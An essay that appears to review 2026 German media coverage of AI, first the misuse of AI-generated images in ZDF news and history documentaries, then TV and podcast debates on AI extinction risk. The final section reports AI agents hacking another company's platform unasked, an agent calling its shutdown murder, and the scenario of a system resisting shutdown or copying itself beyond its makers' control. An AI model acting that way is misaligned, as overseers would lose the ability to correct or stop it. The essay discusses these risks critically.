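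ZDF changed its explanation within two days. On Monday it blamed a technical error, saying the report should have carried a label that was lost during the transfer. A spokesperson added that both real and AI-generated images create a climate of fear. This implied that the newsroom had meant to use the clip, but heise pointed out that the report never discussed fakes. On Tuesday the newsroom admitted that its rules did not allow the scene without a label and context. It apologized and took the report off all platforms. Briegleb argued in *The AI images in the "heute journal" are a serious breach* that the mistake was not easily excusable, because the newsroom had illustrated news with emotional but false pictures.

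A second scene in the report contained no AI but was just as misleading. It showed local police in Florida leading away a minor in 2022, which had nothing to do with the operations in the report. Software that detects fakes would have correctly classified the clip as real. Only somebody who checked where and when it was filmed could have caught the error.

In October the criticism reached Terra X itself, though not Lesch's films. In *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist*, published in the media magazine Übermedien, Warkus (2026) wrote about AI images in history documentaries. He began with a Terra X History film in which men in capes and three-cornered hats plot against British rule in a Boston tavern in 1773. He argued that such pictures reveal more about popular culture than about the event, and that makers seem satisfied if they look somehow historical. One would expect this from a diffusion model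 trained largely on films and paintings, because it reproduces the way they depict taverns.

A reader objected below the article that television used to hire underpaid amateur actors for such scenes, and that their hats were just as inaccurate. This is a good objection to the tavern example, because viewers know that nobody filmed in 1773, and a generated scene misleads them about as much as a costumed one. The objection is weaker for another example in Warkus's article, generated footage of Silke Maier-Witt. She belonged to the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group active in the age of television, so viewers could easily mistake the footage for archive material.

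Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Zeitreise-Videos*, described "Chloe", an AI-generated influencer who films herself in ancient Egypt for an audience of hundreds of thousands. An Egyptologist found many errors in the videos, including made-up hieroglyphs and Hollywood jewelry. Wannenmacher considers an AI label of little help against such errors. Viewers learn from it how a picture was made, but not which details are wrong.

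### Extinction on television

While Lesch's film dealt with people who misuse AI, other programs in 2026 were about whether AI itself could end humanity. Almost half of internet users in Germany already feared that humanity could lose control of AI, according to a survey cited in *Newsletter Informationsintermediaere Vol. 16* from the German media regulator Medienanstalt NRW.

The ARD documentary of November 2026 discussed whether AI would be humanity's last invention. According to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI*, a Nobel laureate compared human history to a day and said that people were probably living in its last second. The usual argument for such warnings is that a system pursuing almost any goal does better if nobody switches it off and it can use more computers and money. If it has the wrong goal and is better than its makers at hacking and planning, they may be unable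 to correct it. The argument gained some support in July, when AI agents hacked another company's platform without being asked to, as Übermedien's *Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten* (2026) noted in its introduction to a podcast with the journalist Eva Wolfangel.

Wolfangel, who has researched AI for more than ten years, objected to how the media tell this story. She argued that the leading AI companies spread fear mainly as marketing, because a system that seems too powerful to stop also seems impressive, and that journalists who repeat the claim are advertising for them. "Of course we can stop them," she said. She also objected that presenting a catastrophe as inevitable makes it seem to be nobody's fault.

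The same dispute came up on ZDF's talk show "Markus Lanz" in October. Ewald's *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat* (2026) reports that a digital expert rejected warnings by Microsoft founder Bill Gates. In the same debate, the researcher Hans Uszkoreit described the rapid development of AI and Lanz warned of its consequences, according to Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht* (2026).

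The companies' commercial interest is a reason to check their warnings, but it does not prove them false. Researchers who do not sell chatbots, such as Yoshua Bengio, have issued similar warnings. The head of the French AI company Mistral, who called the warnings a sham debate, also has a commercial interest.

Wolfangel also takes the danger more seriously than "marketing" suggests. She expects that if the companies carry on like this, their systems will eventually hack critical infrastructure or destroy something else that people's lives depend on. She also wrote a report for *Die Zeit* on switching off AI agents, with a headline in which an agent regards its own shutdown as murder. Such a statement does not prove that the agent is afraid, because what chatbots say about their feelings is unreliable. But an agent that resists being switched off is a problem for its operators whether or not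 it has an inner perspective.

Wolfangel therefore disagrees with the warners mostly about what people can still do. She says that governments can simply ban dangerous systems, which is true of systems that companies have yet to build, since training needs large data centers that inspectors can find. The warners worry about a later stage, when a capable system has copied itself to computers its makers do not control. A ban would then come too late, so their fear is a reason to act on her proposal early.
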